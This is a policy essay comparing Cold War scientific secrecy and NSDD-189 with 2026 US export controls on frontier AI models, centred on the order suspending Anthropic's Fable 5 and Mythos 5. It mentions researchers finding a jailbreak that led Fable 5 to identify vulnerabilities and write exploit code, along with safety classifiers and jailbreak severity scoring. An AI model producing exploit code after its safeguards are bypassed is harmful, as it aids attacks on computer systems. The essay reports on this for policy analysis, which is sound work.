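Colonel Anatoly Kitov, deputy scientific director of the Defense Ministry's Computer Center No. 1, wanted to open some of the military's computing capacity to civilians. His earlier report on Western computing had led the ministry to create three such centers. In 1958 he published a popular brochure proposing a national network of computing centers. In January 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, urging him to automate economic management, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum.

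That autumn Kitov sent a second letter with a bolder plan, later known as the Red Book. Levin recalls in *Our Common Course* that it proposed one network for both the economy and the armed forces. In it, Kitov also accused the Defense Ministry of being slow to adopt computers. Senior army authorities rejected the plan. According to a colleague's memoir published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the party expelled Kitov and he lost his post.

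The army had a secrecy reason to object to sharing its computers, since civilian users would have needed access to a military network. But Kitov had also criticized his superiors to the country's leader, and they would have lost some control over scarce machines by sharing them. The surviving accounts come largely from his friends and colleagues, and they don't show which of these reasons mattered most.

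After that, Soviet scientists repeatedly tried and failed to build a civilian network. Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, attributes this partly to agencies fighting over resources. So opening the military's computers might not have been enough to give the economy a working network.

### The decision to copy the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different speeds that could run the same programs. At the time, only one Soviet series included machines of different speeds with even roughly similar designs, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Programs written for one Soviet computer were often useless on another.

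The Soviet government chose to model its next generation of computers, known as Ryad or the Unified System, on IBM's. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five allied countries, but the agreement probably confirmed a choice that Soviet officials had largely made already. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Academy official had leaked the decision to his journal at least five years before the agreement. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, describes work on three of the models as under way by 1967 and 1968.

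The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* explains that the Soviet Union followed IBM's design because it hoped to save time and money and to use the large stock of existing IBM software. The KGB may have helped, as *Time* reported that its agents had evidently taken an IBM 360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s. The CIA still found the Ryad program at least three years behind schedule, and blamed components, production methods and weak coordination. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a technical survey, called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360 and considered it backward by Western and Japanese standards.

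Secrecy contributed to the incompatibility between Soviet computers that Ryad was meant to fix, because design teams that hid their work from one another were unlikely to agree on common standards. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. IBM's earlier product lines were also incompatible, even though its engineers didn't need security clearances to talk to one another. IBM had the money and management to replace those lines with a single family, which the Soviet Union then copied.

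### A third of the files

The best measure of the administrative effort secrecy required comes from the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, whose archive has an unusually detailed digital catalogue. In *Accounting for Secrets*, Harrison searched the descriptions of 3,433 management files, excluding case files on individuals, for words indicating each file's subject. Of the 1,003 files opened between 1954 and 1982, 34 percent dealt with keeping track of secret documents. Police work came second, at 20 percent.

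Soviet officials recorded each secret document's creation, every transfer, and its destruction or archiving. These records were secret too, so officials had to keep records of the records. Harrison compares the effect to a tax on every government transaction. In 1973, about 1.3 million secret items passed in and out of the Lithuanian KGB's offices, or roughly 1,000 for each employee.

For comparison, he calculated that in 2010 the US Defense, State and Justice Departments spent the equivalent of 3.1 percent of their relevant personnel and operating costs on protecting classified information. One figure is based on files and the other on dollars, and they come from different decades. The gap is large enough to suggest a heavier Soviet burden, but it doesn't reliably show how much heavier.

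The estimate is also harder to apply to a physics institute. A secret police force probably handled a larger share of secret paper than most laboratories did, and a thick file may have taken less work than a thin one. But the KGB seems to have destroyed many of the ledgers it used to track documents, so its true share may have been higher than a third. Harrison is cautious about extending the figure to the rest of the government.

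Counting files also doesn't measure the effects of fear. After the 1947 law, labor camp commanders could not legally tell suppliers where to deliver food, because the camps' locations were secret. Business continued only because everyone worked around the rules, while officials in Moscow spent years discussing solutions that nobody would approve. Scientists worked under the same law, but nobody has measured how many conversations or experiments it prevented.

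### Soviet mathematics reaches the West

The Soviet collapse let economists study what happened when an isolated scientific community suddenly joined the rest of the world. They chose mathematics because the Soviet Union was very strong in some branches and much weaker in others, so they could compare branches where many new Soviet ideas and mathematicians arrived with branches where few did.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012), by Borjas and Doran, reports that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States. Using records of papers, citations and employers, Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers became less productive. These Americans were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely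 to write a major paper. The newcomers' own work made up for the loss.

This finding is weak evidence against openness because it mostly reflects competition. Universities had limited jobs and journals had limited pages, so some Americans lost out when hundreds of strong rivals arrived. The study doesn't measure how much better Soviet mathematicians would have done with freer contact, or what the world gained from access to their results.

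In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) tested the theory that as a field accumulates knowledge, each researcher can master a smaller share of it and so needs more collaborators. After 1990, research teams grew more in branches of mathematics where the Soviets had been strong than in those where they had been weak. Citations of earlier Soviet work also rose more in the strong branches.

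The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), found the same pattern outside the United States. The pattern did not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived in a country, which suggests that both access to ideas and the arrival of colleagues mattered.

The rise in citations is good evidence that Western mathematicians had been missing useful results. This was a loss to other countries, though, and the study doesn't estimate how much isolation hurt the Soviet Union. Most of this mathematics was also not secret in the way missile designs were. Soviet mathematicians published a great deal, and the American Mathematical Society translated some of it. Western readers probably missed many unclassified papers because of the language barrier and the lack of personal contact.

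### Other causes of the computer lag

Ideology limited Soviet computing in the early 1950s. Soviet newspapers and journals attacked cybernetics, an American theory that compared brains and societies to self-regulating machines, as a reactionary pseudoscience. Computer specialists protected themselves by describing their machines as mere calculators, which discouraged uses in biology and economics. The editor of a Russian translation of Claude Shannon's paper on communication theory gave it a duller title so that it would not seem to be about people. The campaign faded after Stalin's death, and by 1961 the party was promoting cybernetics in its program, so ideology can't explain much of the lag in the 1970s.

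Western embargoes limited the computers and components that the Soviet Union could buy, and probably slowed its progress. But they don't explain why Soviet factories struggled to reproduce a design they were allowed to copy and may have had on hand.

Central planning and weak manufacturing better explain those problems. *Time* blamed bureaucracy and the lack of competition, noting that more than 100 American companies made computers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* also blamed bureaucracy, along with poor microelectronics, instruments and test equipment. Even with complete access to American papers and every Soviet laboratory, Soviet designers would still have needed reliable chips.

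Secrecy's effect is hard to separate from that of the other causes because they all reinforced one another. State ownership gave the government control over almost all information, and secrecy helped ministries hide their work from rivals and critics. The archives show that secrecy did specific harm, as in the cases of Maiorov's textbook and the STRELA team's silence, but not how much closer Soviet computing would have been to American computing without it.

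### Why weapons and mathematics did well

Soviet scientists tested an atomic bomb in 1949, put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and built a large nuclear missile force, all under strict secrecy. These achievements are strong evidence against the view that secrecy ruins research.

Money explains much of the success, and espionage helped. The nuclear, missile and air-defense programs had almost unlimited funding and could take people and materials from anywhere in the economy. By the end of 1948, the directorate that ran the nuclear program employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers. The historian Loren Graham, whom Gerovitch cites, concludes that money seems to have mattered more than freedom to Soviet scientific success.

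Secret laboratories allowed scientists more freedom than the rest of Soviet society did. The historian David Holloway calls them "islands of intellectual autonomy", where scientists could exchange ideas with fewer political controls. A scientist in a large weapons laboratory had many colleagues to argue with and lost less from isolation than an astronomer waiting for computer time.

Weapons programs also have one customer and a clear goal. A missile can work well even if nobody outside the program learns how it was designed, but computers become more useful as more people write programs for them and find new uses. This helps explain why the Soviet Union could get enough computers for its most important projects, as the CIA believed it did, while ordinary users fell behind.

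Soviet mathematics is a weaker counterexample because mathematicians mostly published their work. They also needed little equipment, which protected them from shortages. Their success shows that a large community can do first-rate research with limited foreign contact, but not that they would have done as well if they had been forbidden to read one another's work.

### How far the American argument can rely on this case

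The Soviet record supports the claim that controls meant to keep information from foreigners can do harm at home. Maiorov's readers lost access to facts that anyone abroad could look up. But Soviet secrecy included censorship of every paper and was far more extensive than anything the Pentagon proposed for American universities in the 1980s. The Soviet record is therefore of little use in estimating the harm from a 60-day review of a few papers.

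The Soviet case helps test "security by accomplishment", the Corson panel's argument that a country can publish its science and stay ahead by using it faster. Soviet engineers learned from Western publications. In 1949 a Soviet journal used open Western sources to print a full outline of the stored-program computer, the basic design of modern machines. In 1952 a rocket technology journal translated a Western survey of digital computers, and Moscow State University used the translation as the main text for its first programming course. Most of the Western computing literature that the Soviets translated appeared in Russian within two years.

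The Soviet Union still fell behind in computing, which suggests that access to published science was not enough to keep up. This is the strongest support the case gives to the American argument. It is weaker support for the claim that openness kept the United States safe, because the Soviet military didn't need to match the whole American computer industry. It had the computing power it needed to design warheads and guide missiles.

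## Where frontier AI companies fall outside the fundamental research rule

NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on federally funded fundamental research, does little for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they pay for most of their own research, withhold much of it and build it directly into products. Managers usually decide what these companies publish, and they have commercial reasons to keep results private. Export law matters more to these companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Anthropic had to shut down its two newest models worldwide.

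### The 1985 definition applied to a frontier lab

NSDD-189 covers only research that federal agencies fund, so it gives no protection to a lab that trains a model with money from investors and customers. Selling the finished model to the Pentagon doesn't change this, since the government is then buying a product rather than paying for research.

A joint project with a government agency could qualify as fundamental research. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs security agencies to offer companies partnerships that may include joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". If an agency paid for such a study and the researchers ordinarily published work of that kind, the directive would cover the study but not the company's other research. Companies can also support the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),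 Anthropic promised the government dedicated research teams and a large allocation of computing power.

The definition also requires that scientists ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly. Labs do this with only some of their results. In the same post, Anthropic explained how its safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, detect and block dangerous requests. It reported how eight other models had performed on a disputed hacking task, and it admitted that its newest classifier would block more harmless requests. It did not publish the classifiers, their training data, or the weights of the models they protect. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it. Customers use the models over the internet without receiving a copy.

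Outside researchers can therefore learn what a model did in the company's tests, but they can't rebuild it. In the directive's terms, the test results resemble fundamental research, while the methods used to build the model are proprietary research. The labs' secrecy could eventually affect universities too. If most leading work on training methods stays unpublished, even professors who would gladly publish theirs will find it harder to argue that such work is ordinarily published.

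The directive also excludes industrial development, design, production and product use. Hughes and IBM kept exploratory research in separate laboratories, which made this boundary easier to see. At Anthropic, one model can be both a research result and a product. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. When outsiders found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a better classifier and put it into the product in less than three weeks, and it is hard to say when in that work research ended and product development began.

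Training a flagship model therefore meets no part of the definition, and most of a lab's other work fails at least one part. Companies have to rely instead on the exemptions in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to company research too. Falling outside the definition doesn't make the research secret, because the government generally can't classify purely private work.

### A safety paper, open weights and 722 manuscripts

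Suppose a company team studies how to stop users from tricking a model into helping with cyberattacks, tests its ideas on an unreleased model, and posts the paper online. NSDD-189 doesn't apply because no agency funded the study. Once the paper is public, the EAR don't restrict it.

It is less clear how the rule applies in the months before publication. A Chinese member of the team can see the results without a license if the team intends to publish them and is free to do so. A university professor can normally say from the first day that both conditions are met. If a company decides paper by paper, its researchers may not be able to say this until a manager approves the manuscript. In either case, planning to publish the results doesn't exempt the unreleased model, which is an input to the study. A foreign researcher might need a license to see the model's source code, and might also need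 one for its weights if officials treated them as controlled technology.

If a company posts a model's weights for anyone to download and pass on, the weights count as published, and the EAR generally stop applying to them. The training methods may still be secret, in which case people can run and modify the model without knowing how to make another. Similarly, Bell gave away sample transistors before it explained how to manufacture them. If the company's terms forbade redistribution, the exemption would be in doubt.

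In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians ordinarily publish such results, so the manuscripts are closer to fundamental research than most of what an AI lab produces. Anyone may read them, and the proofs reveal nothing about the model's weights. Keeping the model private also does less harm than it would in an experimental science, because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the author found it. However, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the search with the same model.

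The case would be harder if one manuscript contained a way to break RSA encryption. If OpenAI had funded all the work, officials would probably have to persuade the company to hold the paper back. Before the paper was posted, they could also try to argue that showing it to foreign employees required a license.

### The control on model weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It excluded published weights, so a company could remove a model from the controls by publishing its weights. Officials could not have undone such a release, since nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

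The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new rule that formally rescinded it. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a November 18 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the bureau had not yet published the new rule in the Federal Register, and it would take effect only on publication.

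### The order of June 12, 2026

Earlier in the year, before these models came out, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two still tested Fable 5 together before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it.

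Anthropic released both models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

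American customers could legally have kept using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, complained that he had given no specifics. The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

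Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including some of its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in that result. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, named the same center when a House committee asked in July who had analyzed the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

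Lutnick loosened the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his second letter let approved organizations use Mythos 5, and also allowed access for foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

Four days later he ended the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sources differ on how complete the reversal was, and S&P Global called it partial. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, but that Mythos 5 was back only for a set of US organizations while it coordinated wider access with the government. In a July 1 update, it said simply that access to both had been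 restored. These accounts are compatible if the legal requirement ended for both models and the remaining limits on Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's arrangement with the government. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the general public.

### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

Lutnick relied on two powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The EAR allow it to tell a company that a particular export needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach foreign military intelligence. The department often sends these "is-informed" letters privately. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking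 equipment to China.

Critics doubted that a model is "technology" in the legal sense. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify that item. The definition includes the word "models", but Mondaq notes that this wording dates from 1996 or earlier, well before today's AI models.

They also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. A customer in Canada types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. Under the usual reasoning about deemed exports, the customer is like someone who operates an infrared camera without seeing its technical drawings. The Bureau of Industry and Security had taken a similar position on cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote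 access, which suggests that the bill's supporters in Congress thought the bureau lacked that power.

Another problem was that the rule on military intelligence covers specific countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Mondaq found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis in the public record for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

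In a letter of June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't require one.

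Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts murky. He also raised the possibility that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if someone needed them to develop a regulated item. That reading would avoid the question of whether remote access releases the model, since users plainly receive the answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replied that Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, and had not mentioned individual answers or named any regulated item they would help develop.

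The order probably had a stronger legal basis for covering foreign employees who could see source code or weights than for customers who only received answers. The department had little legal support for treating both groups alike.

No court decided the question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that used Fable 5 to build its product and employed developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It argued in its complaint that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion voluntarily dropped the case soon after Lutnick lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*,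 2026).

The rule of November 2026 suggests that officials still read their powers broadly. It requires a license to export advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows the center will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale questions whether current law authorizes every part of the change. The rule also lets the bureau tell individual companies that they need a license for specified items, much as Lutnick told Anthropic.

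### Voluntary review and help with security

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

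The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. This is the closest thing the labs have to NSDD-189's promise of openness, but it is much weaker. It rules out only that section as a source of licensing power, so officials can look for that power in another law, as Lutnick did while agencies were still working out the voluntary system.

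The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the system could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or officials define the covered models too narrowly. On the first problem, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. Admiral Bobby Inman had given scientists a similar warning in 1982, after his bill failed, but Kessler's bureau had just shut down two models.

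The NSA's earlier review of cryptography also dealt with papers, from which readers could learn the method. Under the 2026 order, a company gives officials access to a working model but might never publish how it built the model. Anthropic has separately promised to show the government its reports on misuse of its models before it publishes them, which is closer to the NSA's review.

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5. Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but one provision gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies on the companies' own security. Through these partnerships, the government could share intelligence about threats, help vet personnel, test defenses and strengthen data centers. It could also help companies prevent distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training another one on its answers.

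NSPM-11 doesn't require companies to accept this help, obtain clearances for their staff or exclude foreign employees, and it doesn't limit what they publish. But vetting could influence whom a company hires or trusts with its model weights, so it resembles the research security rules for universities, which deal mainly with people and partners, more than it resembles prepublication review.

### What universities had in 1985

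NSDD-189 gave a university with a federal grant a standing exemption. The university's researchers couldn't enforce the directive in court, but they could rely on it when planning projects and hiring foreign students. Anthropic's models had been on sale for three days when the company learned of its restriction. The June 30 letter lifted that restriction but did not exempt the company's next model.

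Universities also had a published test for fundamental research. It can be hard to judge whether scientists ordinarily publish a type of result, but anyone can read the definition and argue about it. The test for a covered frontier model is classified, though officials may share their assessments with developers. Lutnick sent his order in a private letter that gave no technical threshold, so other companies couldn't tell whether their models would be treated the same way.

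Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have begun drafting a public standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. The government has not agreed to be bound by the scores.

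Finally, universities competed for money and students, but they wanted the same rule and could argue for it together. University presidents protested jointly in 1981 and 1984, and the National Academy of Sciences could examine secret evidence and propose a policy.

The AI companies responded separately in June 2026. The report that led to the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. On the day Lutnick loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Anthropic negotiated with officials almost daily and left the lawsuit to a customer. The most visible joint protest was an open letter from security experts and other technology professionals, which had more than 120 signatures when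 PYMNTS published *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

Rejecting the Pentagon's terms also had different consequences. The Pentagon's research chief sided with the universities that did so in 1984, whereas Anthropic was put on the blacklist after it did so in 2026. A federal judge ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). Related litigation was still under way in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Those cases concern the blacklist, so they don't settle whether the government can restrict access to a model. A university could avoid a contract's publication limits by turning down the money, but Anthropic could not avoid the June export order that way, because the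 order applied to models the company had built without a government contract.

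## Whether the Cold War rules can serve as a template for frontier AI research

Applying the Cold War settlement to frontier AI companies would extend it beyond its original purpose, because NSDD-189 covers federally funded research and the Corson panel wrote its criteria for universities. Few recent proposals on AI cite either document. The clearest exception is *Reclaiming the Future* (2025), a paper on American computing research that focuses on the national research system rather than the frontier labs. It calls on Congress and the administration to reaffirm NSDD-189 and warns that a new "sensitive but not classified" label would only slow the flow of findings.

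### The argument for a template

The case for reusing the settlement has four premises:

1. Open research gave adversaries little of military value.
2. Openness sped up American progress.
3. Researchers and officials could tell fundamental research from product development.
4. The government could classify the exceptions.

If all four hold for AI, the government should leave AI research open unless it classifies a particular project. If one fails, openness might still be the right policy, but the Cold War record would give it less support.

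### Does open AI research help rivals?

The Corson panel traced the serious Soviet gains to purchases, espionage and illegal trade. Accounts of Chinese AI also emphasize channels other than published papers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Several leading Chinese labs deny this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* stresses hardware.

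The best objection to applying the Cold War rules to AI is that AI research is closer to practical use than most science was in 1982. An engineer who reads about a better training method can write the code and try it in the next training run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for secrecy in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He urged the labs to guard their algorithmic secrets as well as their model weights, because he expected China to try to steal both.

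*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers in 1940. One paper showed that graphite would work well as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water to replace it. Publishing the graphite result might have corrected their mistake.

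Secrecy did not protect the bomb project for long. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies passed on the implosion design of the plutonium bomb and information about enriching fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) includes an argument from the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even from labs as secure as Los Alamos.

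The leading AI labs already publish little about their best methods, so the evidence can't settle whether publishing them would be harmless. It shows only that Chinese companies can stay close to those labs without such papers.

### Does openness still speed American progress?

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. The companies now leading withhold their models' weights and many of their methods, so a country can evidently lead in AI without much openness at the frontier.

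Defenders of openness can reply that these companies inherited decades of published research and hire people trained on it. Nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved if they had shared more. Secrecy between labs probably also makes them repeat one another's failed experiments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can also severely damage an organization's deliberations.

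The Corson panel's argument also depended on the United States being able to put published science to use faster than its adversary. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so American labs can test new ideas on a larger scale. But it finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. A method that gets more work out of each chip may be especially valuable to a country that is short of chips. The American advantage in speed is therefore probably smaller than the difference in hardware suggests.

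Other writers want American models to spread widely. The Cato Institute, in a comment to the Commerce Department, argued that developers need their models to be used worldwide so they can collect data for further research. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. Both arguments favor distributing models, which doesn't require a company to explain its methods. For example, a company can collect usage data from customers abroad without publishing anything.

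### Can anyone separate fundamental research from products?

Frontier labs often do basic research and product development with the same model, and much of AI moves from discovery to application as quickly as the fields in the Corson panel's gray area. The panel expected only a handful of such fields, and keeping the gray area small would have been harder if one of them had been as broad as AI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites deemed export rules and invention secrecy orders as existing controls on research. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence altogether, which requires much broader limits than keeping a military lead. It would prohibit some research that makes AI more capable even without more computing power, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. It also leaves room to restrict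 brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain.

Officials could avoid part of this problem by sorting information by type. Weights are files that a company can lock up. Training methods are instructions and know-how for making a model, while safety findings describe how models behave and how to control them. Some research still fits more than one category. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, and companies then used it to make chatbots more useful.

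### Can classification cover the exceptions?

The government generally can't classify company-funded research, and officials may lack the expertise to judge what should be secret. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the United States depends on a technology it "did not design" and "cannot replicate" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

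Companies already keep most of the sensitive material secret, but they do so for commercial reasons, and their defenses may be too weak. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes corporate security as unlikely to stop a well-resourced government. Congress could give officials new powers to classify private research, though these would face constitutional challenges.

This premise is the weakest of the four when applied to AI. The 1985 rule could forbid milder restrictions partly because officials could classify research in serious cases. Without that option, they are more likely to turn to export controls.

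### How far open and Chinese models trail

The Corson panel's last criterion is whether the United States is the only source of a technology. Whether AI models meet it depends on how large the American lead is and how long it lasts.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

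In an April evaluation, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (CAISI, 2026). According to the National Law Review, CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

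Other methods give smaller gaps. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open-weight model's release date with that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed index. Most were two to six months behind, the Japanese edition of HeadTopics (2026) reports, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released only 64 days earlier. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for an Anthropic model on a single benchmark. A small difference in scores doesn't show how many months of work separate two models.

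The American lead is clearest in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it wanted on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so American models did not have a monopoly on automated hacking.

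The British institute estimated that open models' lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months in early 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In late November, however, Tom's Hardware reported that tighter chip controls and better defenses against copying could widen China's overall lag to nine months.

Most of the broad estimates are consistent with a US lead of roughly four to eight months, but they don't establish whether that is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer. She quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible".

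### The Corson criteria applied to three kinds of information

The panel would have allowed restrictions only where all four criteria were met. With China in place of the Soviet Union, the criteria lead to different conclusions about model weights, training methods and safety findings.

| Criterion | Model weights | Training methods | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid development and application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
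| Direct military use, or a production technique with civil and military uses | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes | Sometimes |
| Significant near-term advantage for China | Probably, for the newest models | Possibly | Rarely |
| No other source without equally secure controls | Yes, for some months | Unproven | Usually no |

Model weights, methods and findings can all be put to use quickly, so speed doesn't distinguish them. Finished weights are ready to run, a new method can go into the next model, and Anthropic turned a finding about a jailbreak into a new safeguard within three weeks.

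Military use somewhat separates research on AI capabilities from research on safety. The most capable models can help attack computer networks, and training methods resemble the manufacturing "recipes" that worried the panel. Most measurements of a model's honesty or reliability have no military use. But research on control can, since the armed forces want AI that reliably follows a commander's intent. A paper that explains exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards could also help an attacker directly.

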